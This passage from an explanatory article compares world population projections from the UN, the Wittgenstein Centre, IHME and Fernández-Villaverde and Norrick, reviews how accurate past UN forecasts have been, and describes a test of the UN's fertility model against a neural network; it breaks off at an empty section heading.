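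The cohort-component method needs birth rates for each age of mother, so the UN splits the TFR by age. For most countries, it blends the country's own trend with a standard pattern derived from low-fertility countries where the mean age at childbearing is between 30 and 32. To get prediction intervals, it repeats the cohort-component calculation with the simulated paths in place of the means. The 80 per cent chance that world population will peak before 2100 means that it peaks by then in about four in five of the simulations.

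The range for a single country can be very wide. In the projections that Raftery and colleagues published in 2014, the 80 per cent interval for Egypt's population in 2100 ran from 96 to 184 million.

The width of the forecast range for world population depends on how much countries' errors cancel out. Suppose there are 100 countries of equal size, and the typical forecast error for each is 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the total is only 1 per cent. If the correlation between any two countries' errors is 0.2, the typical error for the total is 4.6 per cent. Raftery and colleagues acknowledged that fertility errors might be correlated in ways their 2014 model left out. This matters because fertility has recently fallen below expectations in many countries at once.

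Analysts have less influence on the results than they had before 2010, but they still make several decisions:

- They select the data sources from which they estimate past fertility, and they review the estimates.
- They limit the mean of the long-run levels to at most 2.1 and don't let any simulated TFR drop below 0.5.
- In 13 low-fertility countries and areas where the mean age at childbearing is already above 32, they keep the age pattern of births as it was in 2023. South Korea, Italy, Spain and Singapore are among them.
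- They change the model's standard projections of mortality and migration for a number of countries. The methodology report lists these countries, but it has no such list for the TFR.

The fixed age pattern is probably wrong for South Korea, where births have been moving to later ages. If the TFR followed the projected path exactly, further postponement would make the population slightly larger than projected. Women in the older, larger cohorts would have more of the births, and when fertility is below replacement, longer gaps between generations slow population decline.

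### The 2024 projection

In the medium scenario of *World Population Prospects 2024*, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, when the world TFR is about 1.8. This projection for 2100 is about 700 million, or 6 per cent, lower than the one the UN Population Division published a decade earlier, when it put the chance of a peak before 2100 at about 30 per cent.

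The total combines very different national prospects.

| Countries and areas | Number | Share of world population in 2024 | Projected change, 2024–2054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population peaked before 2024 | 63 | 28% | −14% |
| Peak expected between 2025 and 2054 | 48 | 10% | +5% |
| Still growing in 2054 | 126 | 62% | +38% |

By these figures, the countries still growing in 2054 add about 1.9 billion people over the thirty years, while those that have already peaked lose about 0.3 billion. The world total up to mid-century therefore depends much more on how fast fertility falls in high-fertility countries, and on population momentum, than on a rebound in fertility in countries like Japan or Italy.

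This was still the current edition in October 2026, when the UN Population Division's website featured it as its flagship report. The UN postponed the next edition from July 2026 to 2027, partly because of cuts in aid, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), a post by The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations. Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, also expects it in mid-2027.

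### What a further fall in births does to the forecast

How new data showing lower fertility affect the next edition depends on a country's phase. A post-transition country might, for example, have a long-run level of 1.6 and a persistence of 0.89. If its TFR turns out to be 1.2 instead of 1.4, its expected TFR is 0.10 lower after 30 years but only 0.03 lower after 75 years, because under the formula most of the fall is temporary. If the new data also lead the UN to reduce its estimate of the long-run level from 1.6 to 1.5, the expected TFR after 75 years is 0.12 lower.

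Colombia, Iran, Thailand and Turkey are not among the 39 post-transition countries, so the model treats their fertility as still declining. If the UN accepts the low recent figures for these countries, their simulated fertility paths will start lower and at first keep falling. But each path eventually switches to the post-transition formula and moves towards a long-run level that depends largely on other countries' experience.

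In both cases, a recent fall in fertility lowers the population forecast, but it has little effect on the TFR projected for the end of the century unless it also changes the estimated long-run levels.

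## Why do other forecasters expect fewer people?

Two research institutes also project world population to 2100, and their figures for that year are both below the UN's 10.2 billion. The Wittgenstein Centre for Demography and Global Human Capital in Vienna projects about 9.9 billion, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projects 8.8 billion. In 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published an even lower projection, in which population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years before the peak in the UN's projection.

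Both institutes use the cohort-component method, as the UN does. The UN Population Division reports that the three sets of projections agree until about 2050 and then diverge. Most of the difference comes from each group's assumptions about fertility.

### The Wittgenstein Centre: schooling and expert panels

The Wittgenstein Centre's demographers divide each population by level of education as well as by age and sex. In most countries women with more schooling have fewer children, so average fertility can fall simply because more women are better schooled. Suppose half of a country's women left school early and have four children each, while the other half finished secondary school and have two. The average is 3.0. If the share who finish secondary school rises to 80 per cent, the average falls to 2.4, even though women in each group have as many children as before. Demographers can predict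 some of this change because girls now in school will be the mothers of the 2040s.

The centre can't work out from schooling alone how many children educated women will have in 2100. It leaves that to panels of demographers, as Ciganda and colleagues explain, whereas the UN estimates its long-run levels from past fertility. The results are similar, with a world TFR in 2095–2100 of about 1.7 in the medium scenario of the centre's 2023 update and 1.8 in the UN's forecast. This agreement supports the UN's figure only mildly, because the panels know the UN's work and much of the same evidence.

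### IHME: fertility from four drivers

IHME runs the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), and its latest fertility forecasts come from the GBD 2021 Fertility and Forecasting Collaborators (2024), in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*. They forecast cohort fertility first, because postponement distorts it less than the TFR. Using women born between 1945 and 1972, they estimate how cohort fertility varies with four drivers, then forecast the drivers and work out the fertility of women born up to 2085. They average three versions of the model, with two, three and four drivers. The fullest version has this form:

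ln[(C − 0.7) ÷ (10 − C)] = β₀ + s(schooling) + β₂ × met need + β₃ × child mortality + β₄ × density + residual

- C is cohort fertility.
- s is a flexible curve, so an extra year of schooling can matter more at some levels than at others.
- Met need is the share of women needing contraception who use a modern method.
- Child mortality is the death rate before age five.
- Density is the number of people per unit of habitable land.

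The expression on the left keeps C between 0.7 and 10, and it reduces the drivers' effect as fertility approaches the floor. A change in the drivers that lowers C by 0.21 when C is 4 lowers it by only 0.07 when C is 1.5 and by 0.03 when C is 1. Fertility therefore levels off near the floor, but the formula doesn't include a rebound. The last step is to spread each cohort's births over its childbearing ages, which gives the TFR for each calendar year.

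| | TFR in 2021 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.23 | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Egypt | 3.16 | 2.38 | 2.05 |
| Pakistan | 3.22 | 1.76 | 1.16 |
| India | 1.91 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Bangladesh | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Brazil | 1.93 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| United States | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| China | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| South Korea | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the model's forecasts, South Korea's fertility stays at its 2021 level, while the UN expects partial recoveries in countries like it. The low forecasts for South Asia are more surprising. India's fertility ends the century below China's, and Bhutan's falls to 0.69, below South Korea's. Population density may be one reason, since South Asia is densely populated and the model gives density the same effect everywhere. No country had such low fertility among women born in 1945–1972, so these forecasts extend the estimated relationships far beyond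 the evidence for them.

IHME's forecast of the world TFR in 2100 has a 95 per cent interval of 1.25 to 1.96, which includes the UN's 1.8. IHME's researchers also tested how much the drivers matter. In one scenario, every country meets the UN's goals for education and contraception by 2030, and each country whose TFR drops below 1.75 adopts family policies that raise it by 0.2. The world TFR is then 1.65 in 2050 instead of 1.83, because fertility falls sooner in poor countries. By 2100 it is 1.62, almost the same as in the main forecast.

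### The objections to IHME's 2020 projection

The 8.8 billion for 2100 comes from an earlier version of the model, which Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020) published in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*. It had only two drivers, schooling and contraception. The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka objected to it on three grounds, which Ciganda and colleagues summarise:

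- Nobody knows how schooling and contraception will develop over eighty years, or whether fertility will keep responding to them as it has.
- The data on present fertility were poor.
- The model handled fertility after the end of the transition badly.

The GBD collaborators have since added child mortality and density as drivers, changed how they smooth past estimates, and added data from 147 surveys, 21 censuses and 634 country-years of registration. The new data partly address the second objection. The first still applies, and may be stronger, because the researchers now have to forecast four drivers instead of two.

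On the third, IHME's researchers defend their approach by criticizing the UN's. They point out that the 2022 edition of *World Population Prospects* projected rising fertility even in South Korea and Thailand, where there was no sign of a rise. They also count 47 countries and territories where fertility fell below replacement and then rose, and it got back above replacement in only three of them. But this doesn't count against the UN's present model, which projects recoveries to levels well below replacement. It matters more whether fertility in a country like India will settle nearer 1.0 or 1.6, and IHME fitted its model to data on women too old to show which is more likely.

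### "Terra Incognita"

In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) start from recent births instead of drivers. They circulated the paper in August 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it in September. Aris reports the paper's main forecast, in which population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056, then declines slowly at first and quickly later.

The 1.65 million births missing from 37 countries are 9.3 per cent of the births the UN had projected there. The UN must therefore have expected almost 18 million births in those countries, or around 13 per cent of the world total. The error is large for those countries, but we can't tell from it whether the UN is equally wrong about the other 87 per cent of births.

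The paper also asks whether fertility is falling for a shared reason. Its authors fit a single-factor model to 236 countries since 1950. A model of this kind splits each country's fertility into two parts:

fertility in a country = (the country's sensitivity × a factor common to all countries) + the country's own trend

The common factor follows the same path worldwide, but countries differ in how strongly they respond to it. It peaked in 1978, according to the abstract reproduced in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Country-specific trends now drive the decline. Of these trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off.

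This result does not imply 219 separate causes. A single factor can represent only one worldwide pattern over time, so if something else spread later and reached each country at a different date, the model would record it as a set of national trends. Marginal Revolution comments that the 1978 peak suggests birth control, with lags, and contraception did spread in roughly this way. None of the trends has levelled off yet, which is evidence against an imminent recovery, but they describe the past, and the model cannot show where the declines will stop.

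Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest declines in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Both institutes' projections rely on the spread of schooling, so they will miss part of the decline if women with little schooling are having fewer children than such women used to. In IHME's model, the unexplained part goes into the residual, which follows an autoregressive process and so tends to fade over time.

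The two economists consider income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and conclude that none fits the pattern. Sawyer (2026) quotes their reasoning at length in *New Paper*, a mailing-list post. They think smartphones have sped up the decline in fertility more than caused it. More expensive housing has no clear effect, because it makes owners richer and renters poorer. They propose "modernity itself" as the cause. In a society of large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is expensive and having no children costs little. Women's position outside the home has also changed more than men's position inside it.

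They present this as a conjecture, and it is a hard one to test. They reach it largely by ruling out other explanations, and almost every country has become more modern in their sense over the same decades, which leaves little to compare. They add that children come in whole numbers, so it takes very little to move cohort fertility from 1.8 to 1.3. The arithmetic is more demanding than that sounds:

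| Children | Share of women when the average is 1.8 | Share when the average is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| One | 20% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 45% |
| Three | 20% | 5% |

In this example, three children is the only family size that becomes unusual, and two remains the most common. But the average woman has half a child fewer. This means that half of all women have one child fewer than they would have had, or that a smaller group have two or three fewer. A small change in costs could cause this drop only if very many women were close to undecided about having another child.

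In the long run, they expect fertility to stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, settle at around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in Northern Europe, and hold at 1.8 only in very religious societies. They expect little more than a small rebound as the postponement of births ends, but they say they don't know. They also argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1, but the UN doesn't project such a return for low-fertility countries either.

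### The four projections compared

| Projection | World TFR in 2100 | Peak population | Peak year | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2024) | 1.8 | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre (2023) | 1.7 | just over 10 billion | around 2080 | 9.9 billion |
| IHME | 1.59 (2024 study) | 9.7 billion (2020 study) | 2064 (2020 study) | 8.8 billion (2020 study) |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | 1 to 1.8, depending on the region | about 9 billion | around 2056 | below 9 billion |

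The IHME row combines two studies because the 2024 one forecasts births, not population. The peak in that row comes from an essay on the website of WWSG, a speakers' agency. The newer births forecast probably implies a smaller population in 2100. In it, births fall from 129 million in 2021 to 112 million in 2050 and 72 million in 2100, which adds up to about 8.1 billion births if the decline between those dates is steady. Subtracting those who die before 2100 and adding the survivors born before 2021 gives a population of around 8.4 billion.

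IHME's 95 per cent interval for 2100, 6.8 to 11.8 billion, contains the UN's entire interval of 9.0 to 11.4 billion. The forecast in "Terra Incognita" is much harder to reconcile with the UN's. For the 126 countries still growing in 2054, the UN gives a 95 per cent interval of 6.7 to 7.3 billion people. Even at the bottom of that range, the world would have about 9.5 billion people in 2054 if the other countries followed the medium scenario.

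### Does the early peak follow from current trends?

Before he had the factor model, Fernández-Villaverde had already forecast that world population would peak in 2055, in a talk at Harvard (Deseret News, 2024). That is a reason to check how much of the forecast follows simply from extending the recent fall in fertility.

World population stops growing when deaths catch up with births. Deaths over the next thirty years depend little on fertility, because most of the people who will die are already alive. A peak in the mid-2050s therefore requires births to fall to a particular number, which the UN's figures make it possible to estimate:

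- The UN expects about 2.2 billion women aged 15 to 49 in the late 2050s. Spread over 35 years of age, and with a TFR of 2.1, they would have 2.2 billion × 2.1 ÷ 35 = 132 million births a year.
- In the medium scenario, population grows from about 9.8 billion in 2054 to 10.3 billion some thirty years later. Growth has to shrink to zero over that time, so it starts at around 30 million a year.
- Deaths in the mid-2050s are therefore about 100 million a year.
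- For births to be that low, the TFR would have to be about 1.6. It could be nearer 1.7, since lower fertility before then would mean fewer young women.

The next table shows how quickly the world TFR would get there if it fell steadily from 2.25 in 2024. The peak years in the last two rows are rough estimates.

| Fall in the world TFR per decade | TFR in 2054 | Peak year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (the UN's projection to 2050) | 2.1 | mid-2080s |
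| 0.2 | 1.65 | mid-2050s |
| 0.3 (the average since 1990) | 1.35 | about 2050 |

World population could still peak in 2056 if the decline in fertility slowed by a third. For the UN's later peak, the decline would have to slow to a fifth of its recent pace, starting now.

Cruder extrapolations give even earlier dates. *Peak Population Projections*, on the blog Do the Math, fits simple curves to recent trends and gets peaks in 2042 and 2033. The 2033 peak is close to impossible, because the world has a little over 60 million deaths a year and the number is rising slowly, so births would have to fall by almost half in seven years. *Watching Population Bomb*, on the same blog, also treats the UN projection's abrupt departure from the pre-pandemic trend as suspicious.

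But there is good reason to expect a slowdown. The next table extends each region's average decline between 1994 and 2024 for another thirty years.

| Region | TFR in 2024 | TFR in 2054 if the decline continues |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.26 | 2.46 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 2.71 | 1.46 |
| Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1.34 | 0.70 |
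| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 2.24 | 0.56 |

The figures in the last three rows are not credible as averages for whole regions. Much of the recent decline in the world TFR came from Asia and Latin America, where fertility is now too low to fall as much again, so the world TFR can't keep falling by 0.3 per decade for long.

A more plausible version keeps the African figure of 2.46 and uses the long-run levels from "Terra Incognita" where they exist: 1.0 for Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, 1.2 for Latin America and 1.5 for Europe and Northern America. It assumes 1.8 for Northern Africa and Western Asia and, for Central and Southern Asia, uses IHME's 2050 forecast of 1.36 for South Asia. Weighted by projected population, these figures give a world TFR of about 1.6 in 2054, low enough for population to peak in the mid-2050s. The early peak therefore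 results from African fertility falling at its existing pace and very low fertility almost everywhere else. If Central and Southern Asia settled at 1.8 instead, or Africa were still at 3.0, the world TFR would be about 0.1 higher and the peak would come some years later.

### Starting data, Africa and the long-run level

The UN's medium scenario projects about 900 million more people in 2056 than "Terra Incognita" does. Only a small part of this gap comes from disagreement about present births. Starting from a world TFR of 2.20 instead of 2.25 removes about 90 million births over thirty years. If every country had the 9.3 per cent shortfall found in the 37 countries, the difference would be about 370 million, less than half the gap.

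A faster fertility decline in Africa can't account for the rest either. IHME's figures imply about 38 million births in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021 and 46 million in 2050. If births there were a fifth lower for all thirty years, there would be about 250 million fewer people. So at least a third of the gap, and probably more than half, comes from lower projected fertility in Asia, Latin America and other regions where the TFR is already near or below replacement. Forecasters disagree about the level at which fertility in those regions will settle.

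The comparison with IHME for 2100 gives a similar result. IHME starts from a lower estimate of births than the UN, with 129 million in 2021, about 2 per cent fewer than the UN estimates even for 2024. If that difference lasted, it would lower the population in 2100 by around 200 million. In IHME's forecast, African births rise until about mid-century, then fall back to 39 million in 2100. That implies roughly 3.1 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, close to the UN's projection of 3.3 billion.

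India accounts for more of the difference between the UN and IHME forecasts than all of sub-Saharan Africa does. The UN expects India's population to peak at about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s and then fall by 12 per cent, to 1.5 billion in 2100. IHME expects Indian births to drop from 22 million in 2021 to 13 million in 2050 and under 4 million in 2100, leaving about a billion people. This half-billion gap comes mostly from IHME's assumption that India's TFR will fall to about 1.0. The UN expects an average TFR of 1.89 in 2100 across the countries still growing in 2054, a group that includes India.

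In the UN's projection, more than 82 per cent of the world's population in 2100 lives in the 126 countries still growing in 2054, so long-run fertility in those countries affects the world total far more than fertility in South Korea or Italy. Most of these countries have had below-replacement fertility for only a short time or not at all, so there is little direct evidence of where their fertility will settle.

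The pace of decline is easier to check. If the world TFR keeps falling by 0.3 per decade, it will be about 1.95 in 2034, compared with about 2.2 on the UN's path. The lower rate would mean about 14 million fewer births a year, enough to show up even in incomplete data.

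## How accurate have past forecasts been?

The UN has published projections of world population since 1951, so many can now be compared with what happened. The world totals have usually been close, but the forecasts of births and deaths behind them were often much less accurate.

### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an American review of population forecasting, compared this and later UN forecasts for 2000 with the UN's latest estimate at the time, 6.06 billion. All the forecasts were too high, by an average of 2.8 per cent. The 1968 forecast had the largest error, 7 per cent, and the 1996 forecast had the smallest, 1 per cent.

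These errors look smaller now that the UN has raised its estimate for 2000 to about 6.15 billion. Compared with that figure, the 1958 forecast was about 2 per cent too high, the 1968 forecast about 5 per cent too high, and the 1996 forecast slightly too low. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN projections going back to the 1968 edition with later estimates for 1970 to 2020. Most were within 1 or 2 per cent of the later estimates, and none was off by more than 5 per cent.

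In *World Population Prospects*, Buettner (2020) found that some past editions' forecasts of the 2020 population were too high and others too low. Buettner, a former assistant director of the UN Population Division, compared them with the 2019 edition's figure for 2020.

The worst forecasts were too low. In 1944 the demographer Frank Notestein, who later became the UN Population Division's first director, advised planners to assume at least 3 billion people by 2000, about half the actual number. The UN's first projections, in the early 1950s, also underestimated growth. They started from a 1950 population of 2.41 billion, which the UN now estimates was about 5 per cent too low.

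### How the errors cancelled out

Forecasts for single countries have been much less accurate than those for the world. The National Research Council found that the average error for countries, ignoring its direction, grew from 4.8 per cent after five years to 17 per cent after thirty. In the world total, forecasts that were too high for some countries partly offset forecasts that were too low for others. Migration causes large errors for some countries but none for the world. Forecasts were also more accurate for big countries, which make up most of the total. After twenty years, the average error was 4 per cent for countries with at least 100 million people and 19 per cent for those with less than a million.

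Errors in births and deaths also offset each other. *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman 1998) compared the birth and death rates in ten UN forecasts with the actual rates between 1950 and 1990. On average, the projected birth rate for the world was too high by 2.0 per 1,000 people a year and the projected death rate was too high by 2.2, so projected population growth was too low by only 0.2. Both errors were much larger in the 1958 forecast.

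| Error in the 1958 forecast, per 1,000 people a year | 1950–1975 | 1975–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Births | +3.2 | +9.4 |
| Deaths | +7.0 | +6.8 |
| Population growth | −3.8 | +2.6 |

The projected population grew too slowly until 1975 and too fast afterwards. The forecast for 2000 was therefore close largely by luck.

The errors in the 1968 forecast only partly offset each other. Its birth rate was too high by an average of 2.3 per 1,000 and its death rate by only 0.6, so the projected population grew too fast by 1.7 per 1,000 a year. Over 35 years, that adds about 6 per cent to the projected population, which accounts for most or all of the error in the figure for 2000.

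Errors in forecasts of births and deaths will probably offset each other less in future. Much of the fall in mortality since 1950 was among children, many of whom went on to have children of their own. The UN Population Division expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to be at age 80 or over, compared with 17 per cent in 1995. Someone living to 90 instead of 80 makes the population one person larger for ten years, whereas a birth that doesn't happen also removes the descendants that person would have had.

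A forecast can also get the total population right but the age structure wrong. In fifteen-year forecasts for Europe and Northern America, the UN projected 12 per cent too many children under five and 12 per cent too few people aged 80 and over.

Some forecast errors came from wrong estimates of the starting population. After China's 1953 census, the UN raised its estimate of the country's population by 100 million. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than demographers had expected. According to the National Research Council, wrong starting populations explain at least 60 per cent of the bias in five-year country forecasts but only about 10 per cent in thirty-year ones.

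Wrong estimates of present fertility have a more lasting effect. In the National Research Council's analysis, they accounted for half of the explained variation in the errors of fertility forecasts. If the UN has overestimated current fertility in countries like Colombia and Thailand, its forecasts for them are likely to stay too high for decades.

### Have the revisions been predictable?

The UN's forecast for 2100 has fallen in each of the last three editions.

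| Year of publication | World population in 2100 (billions) | Projected peak | Chance of a peak before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10.9 | after 2100 | about 30% |
| 2015 | 11.2 | after 2100 | 23% |
| 2017 | 11.2 | after 2100 | 27% |
| 2019 | 10.9 | after 2100 | 27% |
| 2022 | 10.4 | 2086 | about 50% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 2084 | 80% |

Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) shows that the 2024 edition lowered the forecasts for Asia, Africa and Latin America but raised those for Europe and Northern America.

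Repeated downward revisions can be a sign of bias. Suppose the UN publishes a forecast of 10.2 billion but has good reason to expect that its next edition will say 10.0 billion. It should then publish 10.0 billion now. Statisticians call a forecast efficient if it already uses all the available information in this way:

expected value of the next forecast, given present information = current forecast

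An efficient forecast still changes when new data arrive, but nobody can predict the average direction of the changes.

The five changes in the table are +0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.2 billion. Three falls in a row are weak evidence of bias, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The UN has also made large upward revisions. According to Buettner, the 2050 populations forecast in its 1998 and 2002 editions were up to 8 per cent (almost 800 million people) below the 9.7 billion in the 2019 edition.

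The jump in the chance of a peak, from 27 per cent in the 2019 edition to 80 per cent, isn't strong evidence of bias either. If the 27 per cent was right, there was at most about a one-in-three chance that the UN would later raise it to 80 per cent. A higher chance would contradict the original figure. For example, if the estimate had a 50 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent, and was right when it did, the chance of a peak would have been at least 40 per cent from the start.

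The size of the recent revisions is harder to explain. The 2019 edition gave a 95 per cent prediction interval of 9.4 to 12.7 billion for 2100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 billion. That interval has to allow for everything the UN might learn over 81 years. If information arrived at a steady rate, five years would typically move the forecast by 0.84 × √(5/81), or about 0.2 billion, but it moved by 0.7 billion. The comparison is rough, because births in this decade affect the population in 2100 more than births in the 2080s do, and because the UN changed its methods in 2022. Even so, it suggests that the 2019 interval was too narrow.

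One downward revision might also lead to another, because BayesTFR, the UN's fertility model, treats most of an unexpected fall in a low-fertility country as temporary. If the fall lasts, the next edition has to remove part of the recovery that the last one projected, and the forecast comes down in steps. Six editions are too few to detect such a pattern in the world total, where errors also cancel out, so forecasts for individual countries allow a better test.

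### Testing the UN's model against a neural network

Ciganda and colleagues tested BayesTFR against NeuralTFR, a model they built to learn how fertility changes without being given a theory of it. NeuralTFR is a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps. It takes twelve years of a country's TFR, along with the changes from year to year, and forecasts the TFR for each of the next fifteen years.

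The network receives no information about incomes, schooling or policy, or even which country the numbers come from. It also has no built-in phases or long-run level of fertility. Any recovery it predicts is based on recoveries that followed similar fertility histories in the data, which cover 230 countries and territories.

For each future year, NeuralTFR produces a median and the limits of an 80 and a 95 per cent prediction interval. Training penalises outcomes above each limit differently from outcomes below it. For the upper limit of the 80 per cent interval, the penalty for an outcome above the limit is nine times that for one the same distance below it, so the total penalty is smallest when one outcome in ten lies above the limit.

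Ciganda and colleagues trained the network on data up to 1995 and compared its forecasts with the fertility of the next fifteen years. They repeated this from 2000 and 2006. They also fitted BayesTFR to the same data, so the comparison tests the UN's present type of model and not the forecasts the UN published in those years. Three simpler models completed the test:

- Drift extends each country's own recent trend.
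- A linear regression predicts future fertility from its current level and the last three annual changes.
- A spline regression uses the same information but lets the relationship differ between low and high fertility.

The error is the gap between forecast and outcome as a percentage of their average. If the forecast for a country is 1.6 and the outcome is 1.4, the error is 0.2 ÷ 1.5, or 13 per cent. The table gives the median across the 144 countries and territories with enough data for all three tests.

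| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Spline regression | 8.30% |
| NeuralTFR | 8.37% |
| BayesTFR | 8.96% |
| Linear regression | 9.71% |
| Drift | 12.60% |

NeuralTFR's lead over BayesTFR could be due to chance. NeuralTFR was more accurate in only 52 per cent of the countries and territories, though its prediction intervals were also slightly better. Drift was clearly the worst, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend recent declines, including those used in the crudest arguments for an early population peak.

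### Where the forecasts were wrong

The errors depended on how high fertility was at the start, which the overall averages don't show. Each of the 432 cases in the next table is one country or territory in one of the three tests.

| TFR at the start | Cases | BayesTFR | NeuralTFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 90 | too high by 0.08 | almost no average error |
| 1.5 to 2.1 | 140 | too high | close on average |
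| 2.1 or more | 202 | too low by 0.09 | too low by 0.11 |

Where fertility was below 1.5 children per woman, BayesTFR's average error grew to 0.12 in the last five years of the forecasts. NeuralTFR's percentage error in this group was about a fifth lower, and it did better in all three tests. Where fertility was between 1.5 and 2.1, about 20 per cent of outcomes fell below BayesTFR's 80 per cent interval, instead of the expected 10 per cent.

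In the data, fertility rose on average in countries that started below about 1.5 and fell in those that started above it. This turning point was 1.42 in NeuralTFR, 1.53 in the spline regression and 1.66 in BayesTFR. BayesTFR would therefore have projected a small rise for a country at 1.6, although fertility in such countries usually fell.

An efficient forecast should not have predictable errors like these. But they don't justify lowering the forecast for every country. Where fertility was at or above replacement, all the leading models projected declines that were too fast, so lower forecasts would have been less accurate. The National Research Council found a similar contrast in older UN forecasts, which used other methods. Fertility projected twenty years ahead was up to 4.5 per cent too high in industrial countries, while long-range forecasts for sub-Saharan Africa were somewhat too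 low. But the older forecasts were also too high in most other developing regions.

The errors at low and high fertility partly cancel in the world total. An error of 0.08 in the TFR changes the number of births by about 6 per cent in a country with a TFR of 1.3, while an error of 0.09 changes it by about 2 per cent in a country with a TFR of 4, but high-fertility countries have far more births. The balance may have changed since the tests ended in 2021, because fertility in Nigeria, Kenya and several other African countries has fallen slightly faster than the UN expected.

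### How much the recent trend matters

To find out what NeuralTFR had learned, Ciganda and colleagues gave it 28 artificial fertility histories, combining seven levels with four rates of change. Its fifteen-year forecasts rose when the starting TFR was 1.2 or less and fell when it was 1.6 or more. The recent trend changed the size of the rise or fall but never its direction.

They also replaced each country's real history with a flat line at its latest value and ran the forecasts again. The network's errors, measured by the same penalties as in training, were about 10 per cent larger in the first two forecast years, but hardly any larger by the fifteenth. So a rapid recent decline is a good reason to lower a forecast for the next few years. It is much less useful for predicting fertility fifteen years from now, beyond the fact that the country starts from a lower level.

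The success of the spline regression is consistent with this, since the regression contains little more than a rule for how much fertility changes from each starting level. But its result is slightly less independent than NeuralTFR's, because Ciganda and colleagues designed the regression after examining NeuralTFR's forecasts.

### How strong is the test?

The 432 cases contain much less information than 432 independent cases would. The three forecast periods overlap, and all of them include the years from 2007 to 2010. Neighbouring countries also tend to change together, so a model that misses a regional decline makes the same mistake for several countries. Ciganda and colleagues therefore give more weight to results that are in the same direction in all three tests than to statistical significance.

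Very low fertility was also rare in the training data. Only 34 countries and territories had reported a TFR below 1.5 by 1995. That number rose to 55 by 2006 and 89 by 2023. Most of the recoveries in the data were in Europe. In forecasts starting in 2006, BayesTFR, NeuralTFR and the spline regression all projected rising fertility in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, but it fell in all four.

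The end dates of the tests probably make BayesTFR look more accurate than it is. Several recoveries in fertility peaked in 2015 or 2021, when two of the forecast periods ended. In 60 of the 90 cases that started with a TFR below 1.5, the TFR was higher fifteen years later. It has since fallen below that higher level in 51 of those 60, and in 31 it is now lower than at the start of the forecast.

A count that doesn't depend on the forecast periods gives a similar result. Fertility has often risen after reaching a very low level, but the rise has seldom lasted. Of the 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006, 40 later had a rise of at least 0.2 from their lowest point. But fertility has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those 40, and in more than half of the 55 it is now at or below the lowest level it had reached by 2006.

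### Forecasts for 2038

Ciganda and colleagues also trained NeuralTFR and the spline regression on data up to 2023 and projected fertility to 2038. They compared the results for 130 countries and territories with IHME's projections and the UN's 2024 projections. The average TFR in the table weights each place by its 2023 population.

| | Average TFR | Countries and territories below 1.5 | Countries and territories below 1.3 |
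|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for 2023 | 1.98 | 44 | 19 |
| UN, 2038 | 1.81 | 42 | 11 |
| NeuralTFR, 2038 | 1.76 | 58 | 12 |
| Spline regression, 2038 | 1.75 | 50 | 10 |
| IHME, 2038 | 1.66 | 57 | 24 |

NeuralTFR's average for 2038 is only 0.05 below the UN's, which would mean about 3 per cent fewer births in these countries that year. IHME's is 0.15 below the UN's, but a third of that gap already exists in 2024, because IHME starts from lower estimates. The comparison includes only places with a reported TFR for 2023, so it covers few of the high-fertility countries that matter most for the world total.

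NeuralTFR's forecasts differ most from the UN's for countries where fertility is now between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman. Of the 43 such countries in the comparison, NeuralTFR projects that 14 will drop below 1.5 by 2038, and the UN projects that 7 will. The evidence for NeuralTFR's forecast is fairly good, since fertility has already passed through this range in many countries and kept falling in most of them.

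The forecasts are less reliable for the 44 countries already below 1.5. NeuralTFR projects that fertility in these countries will rise slightly on average but stay below 1.5 in all of them, while the UN expects nine to recover to 1.5 or more. Ciganda and colleagues think even NeuralTFR's small rise is more likely to be too high than too low. The projected rise depends mainly on the European recoveries, most of which have since reversed. In countries that reached very low fertility more recently, fertility has so far kept falling on average.

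## Does very low fertility rebound?

In most countries where fertility has risen from a very low level, it has since fallen back. Whether future rises will last longer depends partly on what caused the earlier ones. The UN's projections for low-fertility countries require only a partial rebound, to a total fertility rate of around 1.6. Ending depopulation would require a return to replacement level, for which the evidence is much weaker.

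### The end of postponement

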